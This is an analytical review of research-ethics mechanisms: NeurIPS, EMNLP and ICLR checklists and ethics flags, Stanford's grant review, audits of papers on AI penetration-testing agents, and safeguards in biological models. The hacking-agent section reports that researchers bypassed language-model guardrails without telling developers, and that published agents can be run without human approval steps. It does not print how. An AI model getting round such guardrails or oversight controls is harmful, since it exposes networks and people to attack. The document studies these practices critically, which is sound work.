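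They did measure how often authors cited the same sections. The typical checklist cited each section a little more than twice, and in 132 main-track checklists the average was above four. The most extreme had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Repeated citations make a reviewer's work harder, but they don't show that authors were evasive, because a paper may well describe its software, settings and computing costs in one section on experiments, and that section is then the right answer to several questions.

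#### Contradictions

Jinnath and Zhao report in their abstract that 6% of all checklists contradicted themselves, but in the body of the paper they give 15.5% for main-track papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% for Findings. Together, the higher figures imply about 17% across both tracks. They are the ones to use, because the main-track figure comes with a count and a breakdown by topic, while nothing in the paper supports the 6%.

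A contradiction here means answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a detailed one below it. For example, an author might deny having used or created any data, code or models, then say that the paper documents them. More than half of the papers with contradictions had one in the questions about data, code and models. Contradictions are signs of haste, but they are little evidence of how carefully authors considered harm, because the question on risks has no general question above it to contradict. The organisers could prevent all these contradictions by disabling the detailed questions after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

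#### What accepted papers leave out

EMNLP published checklists only for accepted papers, so readers can't tell from them whether a poor answer ever led to a rejection. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues that included rejected papers. It covered 10,405 submissions and an older checklist on reproducibility. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted at higher rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and also tick more boxes. But authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" whenever they can, and Magnusson and colleagues found some who had given the same answer to every question.

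The checklists also do not show whether publishing them made authors more careful, as the organisers had hoped. Testing that would require similar answers from before the change. Jinnath and Zhao mention 1,975 checklist responses that Galarnyk and colleagues released from EMNLP's sister conference ACL in 2023, but these are answers to an earlier version of the form. Some EMNLP authors may also have completed the form before they knew it would become public, because the June announcement addressed authors who were about to commit papers to the conference.

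### Does a compulsory statement work better?

One response to these results would be to bring back compulsory statements, as *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes for audio research conferences. The paper also criticises the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and argues that it makes researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy. However, the paper's own evidence gives only mixed support for its proposal.

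At the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), authors could use an extra page to discuss ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) included one. Six of those pages reported only that an ethics board had approved the study, and two more contained nothing substantial. The remaining 29 were fairly specific to the field. Thirteen discussed copyright, eight discussed musicians and sound engineers losing work, and seven discussed the misuse of other cultures' music. By comparison, only about 6% of the 2020 NeurIPS statements mentioned labour. It may be easier to identify who might be harmed when everyone in the field works on music, and authors who volunteer a statement may also have more to say.

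The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an ethics statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph on funding, consent and conflicts of interest. Barnett and colleagues consider the statements formulaic, but the authors were covering the subjects listed in NIME's instructions. Some also discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers, which a count of statements would miss.

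Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen contained an ethics statement. Seven of those mentioned effects on artists' work, but only two mentioned that the system might infringe copyright. The developers of Moûsai, a music generation system, had copied about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used their statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting possible infringement, which is plausible because a rights holder's lawyer could quote the admission in court. However, the sample is small, and Barnett's team chose nine of the papers themselves.

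*What Limits Us?* (2026) examines a larger example of compulsory text, the limitations section that EMNLP and ACL both began requiring. Of the papers accepted under that rule from 2022 to 2025, only 95 (0.6%) lacked the section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. Limitations are easier to write about than harm because authors know where their own method fails.

| Conference | Rule | Papers that supplied the text |
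|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Impact statement required | about 90%, without opt-outs |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Discussion of negative effects optional | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Extra page on ethics optional | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Ethics statement required | 98% |
| ACL and EMNLP, 2022 to 2025 | Limitations section required | 99% |

The texts differ too much for a close comparison, but nearly all authors provide one when a conference requires it, and about a third do when it is optional. EMNLP's question on risks falls in between, because authors must answer it but can say that they discussed no risks.

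Whether authors write a paragraph or fill in a form may matter less. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) compares how authors report their use of AI tools at EMNLP, which asks in its checklist, and at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, where authors write free text. Authors behaved similarly at both. Most disclosures were one or two sentences long, and some papers had identical disclosures. AI use is a less awkward subject than harm, so the result may not apply to harm disclosures, but it gives little reason to expect that a free-text section alone would end boilerplate.

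### Hullman's proposal to use citations

Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, suggested a different change in her 2024 post. Authors would discuss possible harm in the related work section, which nearly every paper has, and cite published criticism of similar technology. For example, a team presenting a new face recognition method would cite research on how such systems fail for some groups of people, then say whether its own method has the same weakness.

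Hullman argued that this would suit authors' skills and incentives. Machine learning researchers have little practice predicting social effects, but they know how to find and summarise papers. They expect reviewers to complain about a missing citation, whereas few understand how reviewers judge an impact statement. Critics of a technology also have less reason than its inventors to play down its harms. Hullman was less sure of a further benefit. Since authors often write the related work section early, some might find a problem while they can still fix it.

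Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact statements assume authors are in a unique position to comment on their own work before anyone uses it. Hullman accepted this in part, but thought it contradictory to say that consequences are hard to foresee and also expect people who have never considered them to describe them well.

A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection. If every paper needed a critical citation, authors would rush to find one before the deadline and copy it from each other, whether or not it was any good. Critics would compete to write the standard paper for each technology, and better research published later would go unread. The commenter argued that empty citations would therefore be worse than empty statements, because they would distort the literature as well as waste time. Hullman replied that researchers doing low-risk work could presumably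 still opt out. She added that she was not an advocate of impact statements and saw little value in them in their current form.

The commenter is probably right that many citations would become routine. But readers can look up a cited source and see whether it applies, which they can't do with a bare claim that a method "could be misused". Neither a citation nor a bare claim requires authors to do anything about the harm, so the proposal would improve the description of risks more than it would increase mitigation.

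The same commenter asked for evidence that impact statements had done anything except "pad papers with boilerplate", and proposed a randomised trial in which NeurIPS would excuse half of its papers from the statement. NeurIPS could run such a trial, since it already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year.

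## Did ethical objections from reviewers change the research?

Reviewers' ethical objections are a better test than impact statements of whether disclosure rules changed research. When a reviewer objects to something specific, such as how a team collected its data, readers can check what the team did next.

### How a flag leads to ethics review

A NeurIPS reviewer flags a paper for ethics review by ticking a box on the review form and choosing the kind of expertise the paper needs, such as privacy or legal compliance. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers that year and assigned two to each flagged paper. They joined the discussion of the paper, where its authors could reply. Area chairs weighed the ethics reviewers' comments along with the ordinary reviews, and the few serious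 cases went to the program chairs and ethics review chairs.

The program chairs decided the only rejection on ethical grounds in 2021. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines gave such decisions to area chairs and allowed ethical rejections only for gross violations. Ordinary reviewers can also take ethics into account in their scores. ICML's 2026 review form reserves the two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

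The process depends on reviewers flagging the right papers, and they do so inconsistently. In 2021, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one committee had about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags did carry some information.

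The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in another 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Others had missed papers on face generation or surveillance, which the organisers found late through keyword searches.

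A year later, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers had flagged more than a hundred papers without giving a reason. To prevent unexplained flags, ICML now asks reviewers for a detailed explanation, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a justification with every flag.

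### What conferences did with flagged papers

NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, about 3%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specified changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one other paper because they thought its authors could not carry out the necessary mitigations before the final-version deadline. A journal could have waited for the changes, and at least one has obtained new safety tests from authors before publication.

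The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected no papers on ethical grounds in 2023. According to ICLR, five program chairs screened 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. The organisers accepted five papers conditionally and either accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit.

Conditional acceptance gives a conference the most control, because someone checks that the authors have kept their promises before the paper appears. But the conditions may require changes only to the text. NAACL, a language processing conference, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. Its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* explain that most needed to clarify their procedures for research on people.

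Chairs can also find serious problems without imposing conditions. At NeurIPS in 2022, Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four, but not for 25 others whose issues they called serious.

Ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In about half of the reviews, the reviewer asked the authors to identify or discuss an issue. In 27%, the reviewer recommended steps towards mitigation, which sometimes meant only a fuller discussion of possible defences. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing some in 6%. One reviewer suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive.

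Authors who replied were always open to at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. But it is easy to agree when a reviewer only wants another paragraph, and nobody checked whether authors kept their promises unless acceptance depended on them. The sample also leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews are private and may have been harsher.

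Changes in the number of ethics flags are weak evidence about researchers' behaviour. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions with a flag had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% in a year, and the ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have become less willing to flag papers, and the chairs published no outcomes for the papers that were flagged. Changes to the review form can also affect the counts. Main-track flags for discrimination or bias rose from 47 to 122 in the year NeurIPS began requiring reviewers to name an area of concern.

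### What authors did after a rejection

Authors often revise a rejected paper and submit it to another conference, where the new reviewers may not know about the earlier objection. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed such papers to see whether authors addressed the objection once the original reviewers had no more influence. The study used ICLR because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

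1. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag.
2. They kept the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.
3. They searched a database of scholarly work for later versions, using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and terms from the abstract. This gave them 601 likely matches.
4. They read each pair of papers and kept 446 pairs that came from the same project.
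5. They found the ethical objection in each original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and sorted the pairs into five categories.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

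Authors changed their procedures, methods or both in 76 papers, or 17%. Procedures include consent, data access and model release, while methods include the data, models and tests. Some authors removed identifying details from their data, some introduced ethics board review and others added safety tests. Nishi and colleagues call such a low share "concerning" for a process meant to steer research towards safer practice.

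Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded part of an ethical objection while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concession out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they chose the 25 papers for variety, so the pattern may be less common than it sounds. Authors may have dropped the concessions because a promise to a reviewer is worth little to them after a rejection. Or, with limited time, they may have reasonably worked on the technical complaints first, since in most of these cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

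Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the revisions as "mostly metric based" and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third called peer review "an editorial process", although this team had made more than editorial changes, cutting the part that reviewers focused on and recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling. The interviews illustrate how some authors think about reviews, but three volunteers are not enough to establish how common those views are.

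### How much of the change was due to the flags?

The 17% may overstate or understate the effect of ethics flags on research, partly because Nishi and colleagues found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Most probably had ordinary reasons, such as low scores. The share of papers with a change would be 4% if the flag changed none of the 1,411 projects and 80% if it changed all of them. Neither extreme is believable, but the range is wide because nobody can observe what happened to those projects.

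The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. A conference has the most power over accepted papers, since it can refuse to publish them until the authors make a change.

Some of the flags were probably mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers agreed that 35% of flagged papers had no real issue. If that was the true share of mistaken flags, and none of those authors changed their research, then authors changed their methods or procedures in about 26% of the papers with a real issue. Other objections may have been sound but needed only a new paragraph. If a reviewer asked for a discussion of bias and the authors wrote one, they did what the reviewer wanted, although Nishi and colleagues would count the change as mainly rhetorical.

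Many of these authors may never have received an ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority for ethics review to flagged papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and rejected papers tend to have low scores. Their authors may have seen only a ticked box and a few sentences from an ordinary reviewer, so the study tests the effect of flags more than the effect of ethics review.

However, authors may have made some of the 76 changes even without the flags. Nishi and colleagues did not compare the flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, whose authors also revise between submissions. A team might add safety tests because other papers on the subject now have them. If 15% of comparable unflagged papers gained such safeguards, the flags would have added only about two percentage points, which would be close to a failure. If the figure were 2%, the flags would have added 15 points, which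 would be respectable given that flagging a paper only means ticking a box.

Because a flag depends so much on who happens to review a paper, conference organisers could estimate the difference a flag makes by comparing similar papers, some with reviewers who flag often and others with reviewers who rarely do. Only the organisers can do this easily, since they know who wrote each review.

Authors left the concern unaddressed in 217 papers, which is the best evidence that flags often fail to change the research. Even if 35% of all flags were mistaken and all of the mistaken ones were in this group, authors would still have ignored a real issue in about 60 papers.

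Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper and say whether they changed the research or dispute the objection. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without seeing the old review. This would make it harder to escape an objection by waiting for new reviewers, but it would also burden authors whose work was flagged by mistake. Nishi and colleagues also recommend reviewing projects before authors collect their data.

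### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Since 2020, Stanford University has reviewed the ethics of some AI projects before funding them. Researchers who apply for certain grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must describe their project's risks to society and explain how its design will reduce them. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy reads these statements for the projects that HAI wants to fund. HAI does not release the money until this Ethics and Society Review is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

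Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, evaluated the first year of the process, which they had designed themselves. The panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. It also raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller projects.

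One large team wanted to build AI tutors. Panel members asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system that learned to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to consulting experts in educational equity. Another team, which was developing a way to sense stress at work, committed to explaining its privacy protections in all its papers, so even early review can produce little more than a promise of disclosure.

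In early statements, applicants often named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring applicants to say how they would reduce each risk, a step NeurIPS has left optional.

In a survey, 58% of respondents said the review process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, though another six expected the process to shape their work later. One engineering team reconsidered its main research question and put privacy first. Another researcher might have changed the project but had already collected the data.

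The four researchers make up 25% of those interviewed, but this does not show that Stanford did better than ICLR, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, while Bernstein and colleagues asked a few volunteers what they remembered. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of the volunteers' plans or beliefs from before the review, and some volunteers had applied for the grants because they liked the idea of an ethics process. The study ended too early to show whether the teams kept their commitments. But the interviews do show that an early review can influence decisions such as the choice of research question.

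By November 2024, the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024), and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still require a one-page statement. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While preparing their statement, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They committed to telling users what the tool was for and monitoring its use, and the panel urged them to go further. They then consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate.

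The Stanford group described this case in a letter recommending similar reviews to the National Science Foundation, so it probably picked a favourable one. Grants give a university influence only over researchers who need its money, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore the process.

### Why researchers rarely think about harm early

Without a requirement like Stanford's, researchers seldom look for possible harm at the start of a project. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computing researchers at North American universities who worked on systems that the public might use. All thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They did so when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. One participant said that impact statements make researchers consider society "when they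 are writing" and not when they design their studies.

Many researchers said they didn't know how to address possible harms and felt pressure to publish quickly. One said, "I want to keep going to get the results." Some relied on university ethics boards to catch social harms, although US rules exclude such harms from those boards' reviews. Others assumed that well-meant research was unlikely to hurt anyone.

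The same researchers did respond to problems they had seen. Eighteen had experienced at least one unintended consequence of their work, and 13 described how it had affected later decisions. Three had ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the research. In another case, an adviser turned down a doctoral student's idea at the outset because it could have harmful uses. These are recollections from a small sample, but they suggest that researchers are willing to change course when a harm is concrete or they have not yet invested much in the project.

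Sixteen of the 25 company researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed also began thinking about the impact statement only close to the paper deadline. By then it may be too late even to warn colleagues. One researcher's team published a paper on the limitations of its AI models for describing images, then found that a product team had already built the work into new features.

Several researchers thought the product teams should assess the harm, since those teams decide how to use the research. Confidentiality agreements within the company prevented one researcher from finding out whether a product team would use the work. This arrangement makes it easy for each group to leave the assessment to the other.

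Asking earlier would not solve every case. A junior researcher working on software that swaps faces in images had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but kept quiet because the manager was excited about the project.

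## Do papers on openly dangerous capabilities report mitigations?

If authors report mitigations anywhere, they should do so in papers on capabilities like breaking into computers or writing new genomes. Unlike many others in machine learning, these authors can't honestly write that they foresee no particular harm from their work.

### Papers on hacking agents

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Since 2023, researchers have built AI agents that do much of this work, with a language model choosing and carrying out each step. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it to attack a network without the owner's permission.

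In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited the discussion of ethics in 54 such papers. They searched Scopus, a scholarly database, in June 2026 and kept 35 of the 215 results. Because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, they added 19 that cite one of two early papers on the subject. They included a paper only if its main contribution was an agent and the authors had run it. The sample therefore contains capability papers but no benchmarks or threat reports.

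The researchers scored each paper on eleven points taken from the 2026 rules of security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe coded the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers again as a check, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. Happe and Cito had also co-written five of the 54 papers, including one of the two early ones, so they were partly assessing their own work.

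Thirty-one papers (57%) mentioned that someone could misuse the agent, and eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito describe this as a roughly four-to-one gap between recognising a risk and mitigating it.

The papers discussed benefits much more often. All of them named someone who would benefit from the work, and 72% mentioned the shortage of penetration testers or the value of making security testing more widely available. Only 31% listed attackers among the people the work would affect. In four papers, the authors explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained why they went ahead.

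### What counts as a mitigation

The 15% depends heavily on the definition. Happe and Cito counted a paper if its authors did at least one of these things:

- reported a new vulnerability, or a way around a language model's safety guardrails, to the company responsible
- restricted access to the agent, or withheld it, explicitly for security reasons
- gave defenders advice that was specific to attackers using language models

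Advice is the weakest of these, because it reduces harm only if defenders follow it. Without it, at most five papers remain. A looser definition gives a much higher figure, as these counts from Happe and Cito show:

| What counts as a mitigation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access or reporting a vulnerability | at most 5 | 9% |
| Also specific advice to defenders | 8 | 15% |
| Also generic security advice | 18 | 33% |
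| Also not mentioning whether the code is available | 38 | 70% |

(Happe and Cito print 17 papers for the third row, but their subgroups add up to 18, which also matches their 33%.)

The last row is meant as the most charitable reading. Keeping code private makes misuse harder, whatever the reason for doing it. But a paper that doesn't mention its code is poor evidence that the code was withheld, since it may have been put online later.

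The four-to-one ratio also uses a lower standard for recognition than for mitigation, since a passing mention of misuse counts as recognition but generic advice doesn't count as mitigation. A fairer comparison is between the nineteen papers (35%) that gave a concrete example of misuse or its effects and the eight concrete mitigations. That ratio is a little over two to one, which is still not good.

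Papers whose authors recognised the risk reported mitigations more often. Seven of these 31 papers contained a concrete mitigation, compared with one of the other 23. With so few papers, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if recognition had no effect. The difference is much clearer when generic advice is also counted as mitigation, at 52% against 9%.

Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 24 reported no concrete mitigation that the audit could detect, and 15 didn't contain even generic advice. These figures are more useful than the overall link between mentioning misuse and reporting mitigations. That link is partly automatic, because authors who write that they are withholding code for security reasons have already recognised that someone could misuse it.

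### Protecting the laboratory and protecting the public

Most of the papers (91%) described safety measures for controlling the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. A third of the papers described more than one such measure.

These precautions matter because an agent that strays outside its test network could damage a stranger's computer, but they protect people only while the researchers are running the agent. Suppose a team truthfully reports that it tested its agent on a sealed network of virtual machines and had a person approve each command. If the team also publishes the code, someone who downloads it can run the agent on a computer connected to the internet and remove the approval step.

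Twenty-one papers (39%) included published source code, and another six printed the agent's offensive prompts without the code. So half of the papers gave readers something they could reuse in an attack. Only four papers reported restricting or withholding the code for security reasons, and two of those came from the same research group. The other 23 didn't mention whether the code was available.

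Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of those that didn't. Perhaps people who publish an attack tool feel they have to comment on it. Papers that mentioned the danger were no more likely to keep the agent private.

Researchers deliberately bypassed a language model's guardrails in nine papers, and none of the papers reports telling the model's developer. Three other teams contacted a developer about dangerous capabilities they had seen. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers now regard a bypass as a normal by-product of the work. A security researcher who found a similar flaw in a web browser would usually be expected to tell its maker.

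### Does publishing the code help defenders?

Many security researchers would object to treating released code as a failure. They argue that attackers have the time and motive to rebuild a published method, while defenders are busy with daily incidents and need working code to test their systems. On this view, withholding the code hurts defenders more than it hurts skilled attackers. Secrecy is also hard to maintain and can make people feel safer than they are.

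*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks and defences for language-processing systems. About half (41) did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned misuse. Some authors wrote that their work carried no risk, particularly when they were proposing a defence, but one team pointed out that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

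None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a vendor about a weakness and allow time for a fix before they publish. Some teams had no vendor to tell, because they had attacked small models they had trained themselves. But other teams could have told a vendor, because they had attacked models that Google and Meta still distribute, or commercial models from OpenAI.

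Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers came without usable code, which they count as a failing, whereas Happe and Cito regard releasing code as dangerous. These positions are easier to reconcile when we consider what the code does. Code that exposes a weakness in a particular model helps its developer reproduce and fix it. A general hacking agent doesn't expose a flaw that any single company could fix, so the case for publishing it has to depend on defenders using it to test their own networks.

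The evidence for that is thin. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of their disclosure. This supports the claim that attackers move faster than defenders, but it also suggests that attackers benefit first from a publication, which is a good argument for warning vendors beforehand.

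Eight teams that wrote papers on hacking agents said their work would help defenders prepare. About three in ten of the papers offered defenders any advice, and most of that advice was short and generic. Only one team reported finding a new vulnerability, which it disclosed to the vendor. A convincing case for openness would include examples of organisations that ran a published agent on their own network and fixed the problems it found.

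Most of these agents automate attacks that were already well known. Generic precautions do help against these attacks, and an expert attacker gains little from the agent. A novice may gain much more, but few of the papers cover that possibility in detail.

### What security conferences require in 2026

The USENIX Security Symposium is the strictest of the major security conferences. Its 2026 call for papers requires an ethics appendix of up to one page, which does not count towards the limit for the main text. Authors must consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect. They must describe "both mitigated and unmitigated (potential) harms" and the steps they took to reduce them, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it.

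This rule goes considerably further than NeurIPS, which leaves discussion of mitigation optional. A team that has done nothing to prevent misuse must admit it in writing, which gives reviewers something specific to object to. But the team can still comply by listing the harms it has left unmitigated and explaining why it is publishing anyway, so whether the rule leads to any mitigation depends on how reviewers respond.

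Happe and Cito compared the rules of six conferences for 2026. "Conditional" covers items that a conference encourages or requires only in some cases:

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing harms and benefits | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional |
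| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but none requires every author to discuss misuse separately. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, which leaves authors unsure what to write. In its author template, ACM CCS refers authors to the USENIX policy for details and warns that approval from a university ethics board is not always enough.

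USENIX also wants authors to share their code, and expects reviewers to have access to it when the paper is submitted. Authors may withhold code to prevent others from using an attack before defences are in place, but they have to explain this in the paper. In its call for artifacts (code and data), USENIX warns that it will reject accepted papers if their authors don't share these openly and have no satisfactory reason. Release is therefore the default even for an attack tool, but authors can no longer leave the matter unmentioned, as 23 of the 54 teams in the audit did.

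Most of the audited papers predate these disclosure requirements, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether the requirements work. Only 37% of the papers had the separate ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P now require. Happe and Cito expect authors to meet most of the new requirements by writing more about the people affected and the possible harms. If so, papers may still discuss harms more often than mitigations.

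The rules also cover little of this literature. Of the 35 papers that Happe and Cito found through Scopus, only two had appeared at any of the six conferences, and the rest were in journals or at other conferences. USENIX Security published one of the two, PentestGPT, in 2024. According to the audit, the paper mentioned dual use without giving a concrete example, described more than one protection for the experiment and released the code. The 2026 rules would have required it to list the remaining harms and defend the decision to publish.

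### Signs of change since ethics sections became compulsory

USENIX Security first required an ethics section in every paper in 2025. That year, authors could still choose how to identify ethical problems, but in 2026 they have to justify any departure from the standard analysis.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to before-and-after evidence in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. They searched papers from the four leading security conferences from 2000 to 2024 for terms related to ethics. These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers, and in 28.3% of those at USENIX Security. They stopped at 2024 because the new rule would have made later counts meaningless.

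In the first submission round under the rule, USENIX Security rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because they had no ethics section. This shows that the organisers enforced the requirement and that many authors had not noticed it, but not whether the authors who complied had done anything differently. Voluntary discussion was already growing before the rule, which also makes a future comparison harder because some authors might have become more careful anyway.

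Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 security researchers, half senior and half junior. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had considered ethics more carefully for the 2025 conference than for any previous one, and now builds on that thinking in new papers. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", largely because of the rejections on formal grounds.

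Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one at NeurIPS. Given how authors have answered such checklists, another one would probably reduce formal rejections more than empty answers. Three junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee while still planning a study. Two senior researchers remembered a service that answered authors' questions about ethics but closed because few people were interested.

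One laboratory wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to improve its own research process, then shared it with others preparing papers for USENIX Security and similar conferences. The guide covers planning research as well as writing the ethics section. If other laboratories use it to plan their research, the requirement could influence projects before the experiments begin. So far, this is one group's account of what it intends to do.

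### Safeguards in biological models

Biologists use AI models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical compounds to design drugs and to predict the effects of mutations. Some of these models could also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot refuse a dangerous request as a chatbot can, because they have no representation of what the user intends. Developers must therefore rely mainly on other controls, such as limiting access, leaving dangerous material out of the training data and monitoring use.

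Few of these papers report mitigations. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models, nearly all of which have them. Among the biology-specific models, the figure was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Developers documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5% of all the models.

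Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used language models to find the papers and extract the details. Its staff checked every safeguard the models found but did not read every paper in which the models found none, so the true share of papers reporting safeguards is probably somewhat higher. The result is still close to that of an earlier survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found safeguards in 3% of 375 biological tools.

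Many of the models may need no safeguard, so these percentages are not failure rates. A model that predicts how well a drug candidate dissolves, for example, is of little use to a terrorist. Another study cited in the same report judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The 61.5% figure is more worrying than the 1.4% because it concerns the tools for which safeguards matter most.

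In papers on hacking agents, authors often named the danger but offered no remedy, whereas for most biological models, developers reported neither a risk assessment nor a safeguard. Epoch AI counted only formal assessments, though, so it would have missed the kind of sentence about misuse that Happe and Cito accepted as recognition of the danger.

The developers of Evo 2 did much better. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a model trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. The developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, according to *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, a statement from Arc Institute, the organisation behind the model.

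The Evo 2 team then tested whether leaving the viruses out of the data had worked. On some tasks involving the excluded viruses, the model did no better than chance, according to ScienceBlog. When the team prompted it to produce sequences for viruses that infect humans, it returned only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Better results would have shown readers that the safeguard had failed. Leaving out the data also protects people outside the laboratory, because every copy of the published model lacks the same data.

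*The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that the exclusion also made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses, and researchers might want those predictions for legitimate work on diseases. The safeguard may not be permanent, because Evo 2 is fully open. Epoch AI warns that when developers publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), other people can train it further on the kind of data that was excluded. The tests on the original model don't show how much expertise or money that would take.

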